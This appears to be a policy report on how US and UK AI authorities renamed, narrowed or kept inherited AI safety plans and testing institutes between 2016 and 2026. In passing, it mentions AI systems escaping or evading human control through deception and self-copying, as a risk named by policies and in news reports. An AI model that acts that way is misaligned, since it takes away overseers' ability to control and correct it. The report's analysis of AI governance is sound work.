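# Why New AI Authorities Drop Their Predecessors' Plans, and What This Costs AI Safety

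## What does it mean to discard an inherited strategy?

Since about 2016, governments have published national strategies for artificial intelligence, opened offices to carry them out and, more recently, set up institutes that test advanced AI models for dangers. New presidents, ministers and directors have often cancelled, renamed or rebuilt what they inherited. Whether that is waste or ordinary correction depends on what they dropped, which is harder to establish than it seems from an announcement.

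In this report, an *AI authority* is any public body, office or minister responsible for AI policy, testing or regulation, including a government that hosts an intergovernmental AI summit. An *inherited strategy* is the set of goals, rules, programmes and commitments that a new leader or body takes over from a predecessor.

### Four kinds of policy change

Political scientists were sorting cases like these long before there was an AI strategy to cancel. In the early 1980s Brian Hogwood and Guy Peters divided the outcomes of policymaking into four kinds:

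- **Innovation:** a government enters a field where it had no policy before.
- **Succession:** it replaces an existing policy, programme or organisation with another aimed at the same problem or the same people.
- **Maintenance:** it carries on as before, whether from inertia or because an attempt at change failed.
- **Termination:** it ends the thing and puts nothing in its place.

One episode shows three of the four. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, they targeted three science agencies in the Interior Department, a case the political scientist David Lewis recounts in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002). They eliminated the Bureau of Mines along with its staff and most of its functions, which is termination. The National Biological Service stopped being a separate agency, but most of its people and work moved to the US Geological Survey, which is succession. The Geological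 Survey itself continued as it had since 1879.

*The Dynamics of Policy Change* (Hogwood and Peters, 1982) argues that most policy governments present as new is succession, and that most terminations lead to succession too. *Causes of Policy Change* (Leemans, 1984) attributes this to the crowded "policy space" in industrialised countries, where hardly any subject lacks a law or plan. A new government therefore nearly always makes policy where some already exists. Full termination is rarer still, because every policy creates a clientele that will fight for it. Leemans's main examples of policies that do end are emergency measures such as wartime food rationing.

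Counts of organisations, rather than policies, support this. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) coded 2,071 events in the life of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Its tables add up to 786 initiations and 973 successions, leaving 312 terminations. About three in four events affecting existing organisations were therefore replacements. Replacements also tended to follow periods when many organisations were founded. In commerce, where the New Deal had created many bodies, successions rose from 38 percent of all events in the 1930s to 76 percent in the 1940s. Peters and Hogwood did the coding themselves and admit to judgement calls, but say that most were between types of succession, which would not change the totals much.

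AI policy was briefly an exception to the crowded-space rule. The first government in a country to write an AI strategy could innovate, but the second inherited an office, a budget and a set of promises.

### Five layers that can change separately

"Succession" is still too broad a term, since it covers both a body that changes only its name and one that keeps only its subject. Howlett and Cashore (2007), in *Re-Visiting the New Orthodoxy of Policy Dynamics*, treat this as a basic difficulty for the whole field, because whether a policy is judged to have changed depends on which layer of it one examines. An inherited strategy has five layers worth checking separately.

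| Layer | What it covers | What counts as a change |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The title of the body, programme or document | A new title |
| Goals | The problem to solve and the standard of success | Someone adds, removes or reorders an aim in the governing law, order or mandate; new wording in a press release is not enough |
| Instruments | Rules, tests, agreements and money | The authority repeals a rule, stops running a test, lets an agreement lapse or moves the funds |
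| People | Leaders, staff and the experts they rely on | So many leave that the successor must relearn the work; a new director alone is a small change |
| Records | Data, test results, methods, case files and guidance | The successor loses them, withdraws them or stops adding to them |

*Relabelling* is a change of name in which most of the work continues. Similarly, Lewis does not count an agency as terminated in his data if it only took a new name or moved whole into a larger one. The name is the easiest thing to observe and the least informative. The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, once the AI Safety Institute, is on its third name, which Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), gives as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Neither renaming shows what happened to its work.

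The reverse also happens. Peters and Hogwood cite the US Army Corps of Engineers, which took a markedly different approach to the environment without any significant change in its structure, so anyone tracking only names and organisation charts would have missed the shift.

A new government can change its policy instruments while keeping the main goal, and Leemans gives a good example from the Netherlands. In February 1953, a storm flood killed 1,835 people in the country's south-west. Engineers then planned to dam most of the sea arms there and cut the risk of flooding to one in 4,000 a year. They left the widest and hardest arm, the Oosterschelde, until last. By then a movement had formed to protect its tidal environment, but the responsible minister and his Department of Waterways refused to reconsider. A coalition that took office in 1973 appointed a new committee, which within six months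 recommended a half-open dam that would let the tides through and close in a storm. It would be defensible but badly misleading to say that the new government scrapped the flood plan, because it kept the goal of safety, added conservation, and changed the dam's design to serve both.

### A worked example: the Interstate Commerce Commission

The fullest example is the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which Congress created in 1887 to protect shippers from the pricing practices of railroad companies. Congress later gave it power over trucking as well. On 29 December 1995, Congress passed the ICC Termination Act. Title I abolished the commission, effective three days later, and Title II created a Surface Transportation Board to take over much of the commission's remaining work.

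The ICC's name was dropped, but under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, any mention of the ICC in another federal law or regulation now refers to the Board or the Secretary of Transportation, as appropriate.

*Abolishing a Federal Agency* (Hogue, 2024), a Congressional Research Service history, describes a commission that had come to manage the country's surface transport by the 1970s. Its successor had narrower goals. It received the core rail functions and some disputes from outside rail, while trucking licences and similar work went elsewhere in the Department of Transportation. Congress repealed many other duties.

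Orders, rules, permits and licences connected with the transferred functions stayed in force until someone with authority changed them. But the Surface Transportation Board had to promptly rescind any regulation whose legal basis Congress had repealed and not re-enacted. According to the case list on the Board's *STB Statutes* page, the first decision in its bound reports transferred the ICC's regulations, and each of the next eight removed an obsolete set.

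The two stories differ most on personnel. Every sitting commissioner became a Board member and kept their existing term. But the commission's workforce had fallen from 2,168 in 1978 to 647 in 1993, and the Board had a budget for 135 positions in fiscal year 1998. The drop from 647 to 135 somewhat overstates the loss, since some employees moved to the Department of Transportation along with their functions.

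Records went to whichever agency took over the work. The Board finished pending cases under functions it had kept, passed those under transferred trucking functions to the department, and closed those under functions that no longer existed.

Whether Congress abolished the ICC depends on how abolition is defined. The organisation ended, as did much of its former work, but a shipper with a rail complaint in January 1996 would have faced the same commissioners and largely the same rules. Hogue calls this "a gradual and incomplete elimination". It was gradual because Congress had removed most of the commission's power through a series of laws from 1976 onwards, before formally ending it in 1995. Lewis counts the case as a termination, while Hogwood and Peters's definition makes it a succession. Both classifications are valid, so a reader comparing two counts of abolished agencies needs to know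 which definition each one uses.

### Credit and blame

The word "abolished" is also useful in political speeches. In his State of the Union address of January 1995, President Clinton named the ICC among more than 100 programmes that "we do not need", although six months earlier his administration had opposed a House move to cut off the ICC's funding.

Political scientists call the incentive here *credit-claiming*. David Mayhew, in *Congress* (1974), defined it as acting so that people who matter politically believe one is "personally responsible for causing the government" to do something they want. They will then want to keep that politician in office to get more of the same. Mayhew was writing about individual members of Congress, who struggle to get credit for anything large because voters know that hundreds of others were involved. A president or minister who opens a new institute has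 less of that problem.

*Blame avoidance* is acting to avoid being held responsible for something bad. Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that this motive is stronger than the desire to claim credit, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Politicians respond by keeping awkward matters off the agenda, finding scapegoats, passing decisions to someone else or joining whichever side is already winning.

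### Why safety goals are a special case

A safety programme produces little that anyone can claim credit for, because when it works, the usual result is that an accident does not happen.

Timing makes this worse. Suppose that, without protection, a disaster has a 1 in 100 chance of striking in any year. A leader who scraps the protection and serves four years has a 96 percent chance (0.99⁴) of leaving office before it strikes. Over thirty years the chance of at least one disaster is about 26 percent, but by then somebody else is in charge. A leader who keeps the protection has little to show for it, since four quiet years were likely anyway. The Dutch sea defences, begun in the mid-1950s and due for completion in the mid-1980s, needed support from a long line of ministers who could expect little visible return. The problem is harder still for advanced AI, because nobody has a reliable estimate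 of the annual risk.

The best evidence on how voters treat prevention comes from natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares US disaster spending with election returns. It found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness, even though it estimates that a dollar of preparedness saves about fifteen dollars in later damage.

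*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues that the public does care about prevention. Healy and Malhotra measured votes, which are not evidence of what people think about spending they never heard of. In two large national surveys, big majorities favoured prevention and preferred it to relief, even when told it would mean higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. State ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as other measures did. The paper suggests that relief gets noticed because it follows a newsworthy event, and that officials underestimate how much their constituents want prevention. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) explains underspending on prevention differently, using a formal model in which voters do not know politicians' motives. In the model, fully rational voters re-elect incumbents at very high rates while knowing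 that those incumbents spend too little on prevention.

These accounts disagree about what voters want, but they are all consistent with an incumbent neglecting prevention and losing few votes over it, which is what matters for an inherited safety programme. None of this research is about AI, and voters are much more familiar with floods than with model evaluations. The finding could plausibly apply to AI safety, but this has not been tested.

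### When replacement becomes churn

Dropping a predecessor's plan can still be legitimate. Elections exist partly so that governments can change course, including on programmes labelled as safety work. Peters and Hogwood list four ordinary reasons why successions and terminations follow a wave of new bodies. The problem may have gone away. The founders, working fast, may have made mistakes that need repair. A sound policy may need a new organisation to develop further. Or political priorities may have changed. The second and third reasons could easily apply within a few years to bodies set up in a hurry for a fast-moving technology.

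*Churn* is the narrower charge that plans are replaced repeatedly without a matching gain in evidence or performance. A single change of direction, however sweeping, is not churn. To support the charge, a critic has to show which layers changed each time and what the plan produced before and after each change.

That comparison is rarely neutral, as Lewis illustrates with the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender caught in a scandal over political influence on its loans. After congressional investigations in 1950 and 1951, both parties agreed that its lending policy had gone wrong. Democrats mainly wanted to reorganise it under a single administrator, while Republicans wanted to abolish it. Since the same failure supported both remedies, showing that an inherited body performed badly does not by itself justify replacing it. The replacement has to perform better, and it has to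 operate long enough for anyone to tell whether it does.

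## What happened to US federal plans for AI safety?

The US presidency has changed party three times since the first federal AI plan came out in 2016, and some plans have survived better than others. A research plan from the Obama years kept all its priorities through two of those changes. President Biden's 2023 order on AI lasted less than fifteen months. The Commerce Department's testing centre kept most of its work when a new administration took over and renamed it, but in 2026, under the same president, it lost two directors and stopped publishing.

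### Research plans and the 2020 Act

In October 2016 the Obama administration published the first National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan, which set seven priorities for federally funded research. The fourth was to ensure that AI systems are safe and secure. Trump's first administration updated the plan in 2019, keeping all seven priorities and adding an eighth, on partnerships between government and outside bodies such as companies. Biden's administration updated it again in 2023, keeping those eight and adding a ninth, on international collaboration.

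In Hogwood and Peters's terms, this is close to pure maintenance. But it is weaker evidence of commitment than it looks, because the plan doesn't bind any company or guarantee a budget.

Congress then gave federal AI work a basis in law. CounselStack's copy of *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* dates the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 to 1 January 2021, as one division of a much larger statute. That statute was the annual defence bill, which Congress passed over a veto that Trump had issued for reasons unrelated to AI. The Act set up a White House office to coordinate AI research. It also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards, to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST published the framework in January 2023, so a task that Congress assigned while Trump was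 president was completed under Biden.

### Order 14110 and its revocation

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. A president can issue one without a vote in Congress, and any later president can revoke it the same way. Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023.

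Most of Biden's executive order on AI set tasks and deadlines for agencies, but the part that mattered most for advanced AI applied to companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president place demands on industry. He required developers to report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any model known at the time had used. They had to describe the training, say how they were protecting the model from theft, and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do dangerous things. The order was aimed at models that might help amateurs build biological or chemical weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or escape human control through deception.

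Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of other Biden orders. Three days later he signed order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it US policy to sustain and enhance the country's dominance in AI and called for systems free of ideological bias. In another order that December, he wrote that he had revoked "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry" (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025).

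The reporting duty ended when Trump revoked the order, and he put no other duty in its place. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports regular, but had not finished it when he took office.

Order 14179 told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Agencies had already completed many of their tasks by then, and revoking Biden's order did not by itself undo that work. For example, guidance that NIST had issued in 2024 stayed available.

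### The budget office memos

In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for how federal agencies run themselves, issued memo M-24-10 on agencies' own use of AI. Order 14179 gave OMB 60 days to bring that memo and a companion memo on buying AI into line with the new policy. OMB replaced M-24-10 with memo M-25-21 on 3 April 2025, about ten days late.

M-25-21 kept much of M-24-10. Both memos required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses, and required the larger agencies to set up a governance board. M-24-10 also set minimum safeguards for two categories of AI use, those that could affect people's safety and those that could affect their rights. M-25-21 merged these into a single "high-impact" category and kept most of the safeguards, including testing before use, a written impact assessment, continued monitoring,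 trained operators, human oversight and a way to appeal.

If a veterans' hospital wants software that predicts which patients are at risk, both memos require it to test the software first, assess the likely effects and keep monitoring the results. M-24-10 also required it to check for and reduce discrimination by the algorithm, and to let patients opt out in favour of a human where practicable. M-25-21 omits both requirements. It also gave agencies until April 2026 to comply, although the old deadline of December 2024 had already passed, and recast chief AI officers as promoters of adoption as well as managers of risk.

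Of the layers set out earlier, OMB changed the name, reordered the goals and kept most of the instruments. One reason is that laws from 2020 and 2022 require OMB to issue guidance of this kind and agencies to keep inventories. The inventories began with an order Trump signed in December 2020, so part of what his officials inherited from Biden was originally Trump's own policy.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

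The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and housed it within NIST. The order did not create the institute, so revoking the order did not abolish it. Commerce wanted the institute to support standards for testing AI models, work on authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers somewhere to evaluate new risks.

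The institute's most important tools were voluntary agreements that it signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute* describes them as memorandums of understanding that gave the institute access to the companies' models. Staff could test major new models before and after release. The agreements were not based on order 14110, so they too remained in place after it was revoked.

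The institute's first director left in February 2025. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the institute's first change of name, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Lutnick complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

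The task list that the Department of Commerce published with this complaint is a better guide to the plans than the complaint itself. CAISI would stay inside NIST and would still make voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate their models and help write guidelines. Its new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems, tracking international competition and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

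Observers disagreed about how much this changed. FedScoop, a federal technology news site, judged that the body's main role "appears to be more or less the same". Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness.

FedScoop was comparing instruments, where the continuity is plain, while Carvao was describing goals. In June 2025 the centre had no founding statute, so Lutnick's task list was the closest thing it had to a mandate. In it, Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" allow for other risks, but a focus on what testers can already demonstrate is hard to reconcile with preparing for dangers that have not arrived. The list omits escape from human control, which order 14110 had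 named as a concern. The closest item, "covert, malicious behavior", appears only in a task about adversaries' systems.

The work continued for another year. CAISI published evaluations, including one that reported security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 expanded its role, giving it a leading part in evaluating advanced models for national security risks. The centre renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, though that alone is little evidence of whether the terms became broader or narrower. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. This raised the number of partners from two to five, and by that measure its reach was greater under Trump than under Biden.

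### Two directors and a new order

CAISI's leadership was already unstable when it signed those agreements. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, would fill in. Raman still held both jobs in November.

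Control was also moving elsewhere. In October, Reuters relayed a report by the news site The Information that Lutnick had invited two White House officials about six months earlier to manage the centre jointly with him. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The invitation would have come around the time of the April firing.

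Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. In late May, the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft after inviting AI executives to a signing (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). An earlier draft had asked developers for 90 days' access to advanced models (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026), but the signed order asks for up to 30 days.

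Officials first develop a classified set of benchmarks for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then uses these benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models may voluntarily give the government access to them for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under a further clause, none of this can be read as authority to require a licence.

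The order assigns the job to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. These agencies must consult several other bodies, including the Commerce Department through NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, which had signed three testing agreements the month before.

The June order restores part of order 14110, which Trump had cancelled. The federal government again has a formal process for examining the most advanced models before their general release. But developers now give access voluntarily, whereas order 14110 required them to report. The benchmarks are classified and measure only cyber capabilities, with no mention of biological weapons or loss of control. CAISI's own agreements may cover those dangers, but the order does not require that.

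Trump justified the order by writing that advanced AI now raised security considerations that called for coordinated action. He also repeated his criticism of Biden, writing that his own administration had succeeded by "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that its predecessor imposed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) likewise combined two goals, cyber defence and keeping the country's lead in AI. Critics doubted that the government could do both. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that cuts to agencies, contradictory impulses on regulation and openness to outside interests had undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI. As an example of chaos, it cited a federal ban, imposed the week after the order, on foreigners using Anthropic's model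 Claude Fable 5.

### The halt to public reports

Later that month, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that this was a pause while officials put the June order into effect. Gizmodo relayed the Journal's story in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* and described the move as part of a fight inside the White House over who should review powerful models and how much of the work the public should see.

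There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A detailed account of how a model breaks into computer networks could help people who want to do the same, and the order had just classified the government's cyber benchmarks. But that is a reason to withhold sensitive findings, and the halt went much further by covering all publication. If the purpose was to wait for the new system, that would justify only a temporary halt. The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set that system up. In October Reuters described the centre as already having a role in the testing framework, but in November ABC News was still reporting that publication had stopped.

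One of the earliest objections came from the president's own party, when Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios in June. In the letter, which his office published with *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he supported giving the NSA a role but asked that CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He made his case on competition, arguing that open findings help American companies and outside researchers build better models and tests, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese products. He addressed the letter to two White House officials and not to the Commerce Secretary, whose department houses CAISI. This fits The Information's account of who was running CAISI by then.

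The centre stopped publishing reports in June 2026, which for outsiders is the most serious change in its history so far. Critics had worried about its renaming in 2025, but reports kept appearing after that. The centre may well still be running tests in private, and it may still hold all its data. But outside researchers cannot check a method they have not seen, and a later administration that distrusts the results will have no public record to compare them with.

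### Closer to the White House

On 12 October Reuters reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official had told The Information that the move was needed because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

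All of these sources were anonymous, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions. One account describes a planned transfer and the other an informal request, but they agree that the centre's leaders now answer to people close to the president. No official has denied this on the record.

Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make these decisions. Others thought being nearer to Trump could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. ABC News puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, though it is supposed to examine products from some of the richest companies in the world. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers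 to increase its funding.

The centre's reporting line to the White House matters more because the centre publishes nothing, so outsiders have no way to tell whether politics has affected its work. They could judge this if it published its methods and results, even if it still answered to the White House.

Meanwhile, Trump had set up a new body above it, the "Super Intelligence Force", which he announced in early October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump also made Clayton his "AI czar", to coordinate federal efforts to keep the country ahead. In September, after alarming reports of AI systems evading their makers'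 control, Trump had asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November, his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

### "Super intelligence"

The force takes its name from the most sweeping relabelling in this record. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the idea became policy within about a week. Trump first tried the term at the United Nations, complaining that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super" and "superior", and "super" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes.

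Researchers usually reserve the word "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The order uses it for anything that meets the definition of AI in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. For example, a spreadsheet tool that counted as AI before the order now counts as super intelligence, with the same legal duties. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt.

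Agencies moved at different speeds. NIST's general page on AI, created in 2017, has been titled *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017) since at least 30 September, the day after Trump signed the order. The State Department applied the change to emails, speeches, websites and job titles, but told staff not to change legal language or historical records, as DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*. By 12 October the testing centre had taken its third name, CAISSI, presumably because of the order.

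In November the renaming reached the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which had itself succeeded several bodies, including the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, in 2022. Officials said its programmes would continue under the new name. It is too early to check that promise against budgets or staffing, but nothing suggests the renaming itself ended any work. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, notes that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

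On 6 December, Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still used "AI", although Trump had called people who avoid his new term "the enemy". Kratsios had until 28 November to draft a proper definition for Congress, but Giella still found confusion about what the word means. Trump said that week that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

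### The record by layer

The table scores each episode on the five layers. "Unclear" means that public evidence does not settle the matter.

| Episode | Name | Goals | Instruments | People | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research plan, 2016 to 2023 | Kept | Kept, two added | None to change | Unclear | Kept |
| Order 14110, January 2025 | Dropped | Replaced | Reporting duty ended, rest reviewed | Unclear | Partly kept |
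| Budget office memo, April 2025 | Changed | Reordered | Mostly kept | Posts kept | Inventories kept |
| Testing centre, June 2025 | Changed | Narrowed towards security and competition | Kept, later extended | First director had left | Reports continued |
| Testing centre, 2026 | Changed | No formal change | New agreements, but a role for other agencies | Two directors lost | Reports stopped |
| Pentagon AI office, November 2026 | Changed | No announced change | Said to continue | Unclear | Unclear |

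The Pentagon office and the testing centre both got new names in the autumn of 2026, but the only documented losses of substance were at the centre, and they came before it was renamed.

A change of party is enough to explain why Trump, a Republican, cancelled his Democratic predecessor's order in January 2025 after campaigning against it. It cannot explain much of what happened in 2026, because Trump was president throughout that year. His Commerce Secretary had given CAISI its name and task list, and his administration had chosen the director who lasted a few days and drafted the order that the White House shelved in May.

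The White House gave the centre more work in July 2025, and the centre was still signing up new companies in May 2026. This suggests that Republicans were not just slow to close a Biden-era body.

Two other explanations fit the dates better. AI had advanced quickly, and a government that saw it mainly as an industry to promote in early 2025 had good reason to see it as a security problem by mid-2026. That would favour the NSA over a standards agency. The Commerce Department and the White House were also competing for control, as shown by the joint management that began around April and the complaint about coordination in October. New evidence about AI could justify the move towards security agencies, but it is harder to see how it could justify losing two directors in four months.

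## Do other governments and international bodies show the same pattern?

In the United States, the clearest break with earlier plans came with a change of party, but most of the upheaval of 2026 happened under one president. In other countries, dropped plans are even less closely linked to new leaders. Britain's AI testing institute has worked for three prime ministers from two parties and kept most of its programme. Canada and Australia dropped plans for binding AI rules while the same party stayed in power, and the European Commission dropped one such plan under the same president.

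### A British institute under three prime ministers

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2023), a site that republishes parliamentary records, gives its funding as £100 million and its original aim as helping the country adopt new AI. By that September it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 2 November, as his AI summit at Bletchley Park closed, Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described the change as putting the taskforce "on a permanent footing".

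Sunak also split the taskforce's work. The institute would continue the safety research and testing (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*), while the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) kept the work on finding public-sector uses for AI and building up British capability. This was probably the largest change to the body's purpose so far, and it came within seven months, under the prime minister who founded the body.

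The founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed four areas for testing: capabilities that criminals or hostile groups could misuse, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of human control. So the institute's remit already covered security as well as safety before its name changed.

Labour won the general election of July 2024, and Keir Starmer's government kept the institute. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* set out plans for the institute to add a team on criminal misuse and no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". That was not quite right, since its founding paper had included biased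 outputs and systemic discrimination in what it should evaluate.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that DSIT would deal with the missing part, bias, through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies. The government therefore kept working on bias, but supporting new remedies is different from testing the newest models for it.

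Loss of control, one of the four original concerns, remained on the institute's agenda after the governing party and the institute's name changed. The AI Security Institute's listed research areas include alignment (whether systems behave as intended), control, and autonomy, which covers systems that copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. Kyle's letter also said that dangers might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain must not ignore this. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* had predicted a bigger retreat, in which the institute would drop "the risks of AI" as well and turn to cybersecurity and crime.

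The UK government's *AI Safety Institute* entry in the official register lists the institute as closed on 14 February 2025 because its name had changed. Anyone who counted closures from that register without checking the reasons would wrongly include the institute, which was still operating. Ian Hogarth, who had led the taskforce, still chaired the institute in 2026.

The budget also stayed fairly stable. DSIT's research plans gave the institute £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. That is a 9 percent cut before accounting for inflation. But the plan runs past the latest date for the next general election, though a new government could still change it.

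### What survived the end of its parent department

A harder test came in July 2026, when Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as Labour prime minister. In his first week he abolished DSIT, which Sunak had created three years earlier, and scrapped what remained of Starmer's digital ID scheme (Ball, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, 2026). The institute survived DSIT's abolition and moved to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Burnham also set up an AI Taskforce in a new office serving the prime minister and cabinet.

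Most of the criticism concerned DSIT. Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, objected that such a reorganisation can cost hundreds of millions of pounds and that Burnham was mostly returning functions to where they had been before 2023. She thought DSIT had just got through the disruption of being set up (*Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*). Responsibility for AI also became more scattered, with the government's AI incubator going to the culture department and AI adoption in the wider economy to the business department. Ball found it unclear how much of this the AI minister would oversee. On 11 September, Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that parts of the old department had still not been assigned to a new one.

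DSIT did have problems. Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the same think tank, listed low morale, "perpetual restructuring" and slow progress in important areas. But breaking up the department seems unlikely to fix perpetual restructuring, because it is another restructuring. The break-up looks more like churn than anything that has happened to the institute, although five months is too short a time to compare the new arrangement with the old one.

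The institute's own work seems to have continued. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that it was testing the latest models, following work with developers and the US government. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) included loss of control among the risks that ministers would consider in a cybersecurity bill.

On 30 November Burnham went further, telling a committee of MPs that the institute had warned him that AI might soon advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. In the transcript that Byrne (2026) published as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he gives "credit to Rishi Sunak" for establishing the institute and calls it a global asset. It is easy to praise a rival who left office more than two years ago, and Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, wants to call the international agreement he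 is seeking the "Manchester Compact". Even so, he built his own initiative on the inherited institute when he could have started a new body.

He also gave the institute more to do. It is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The November Budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but the institute's share is unclear.

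The institute lacks legal power. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) praises its record but points out that the institute cannot compel a company to share a model, and that its access to models before release has come under threat. Three prime ministers have kept the institute open, but companies could still make it much less useful by withdrawing their cooperation.

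### A supercomputer cancelled and revived

Labour broke more sharply with another of Sunak's plans. In October 2023, his government had announced that the University of Edinburgh would host an £800 million "exascale" supercomputer, able to perform a billion billion calculations a second. On 2 August 2024, about a month after taking office, Labour declined to pay for it. The university had already spent £31 million on a new wing to house it (Data Center Dynamics' *University of Edinburgh's vice chancellor lobbies politicians to restore exascale supercomputer funding*). Ministers also shelved £500 million for the AI Research Resource, a network of supercomputers for researchers.

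The AI Security Institute has priority access to the Research Resource and the exascale programme, so delays to them can also affect safety work, even though neither is a safety programme.

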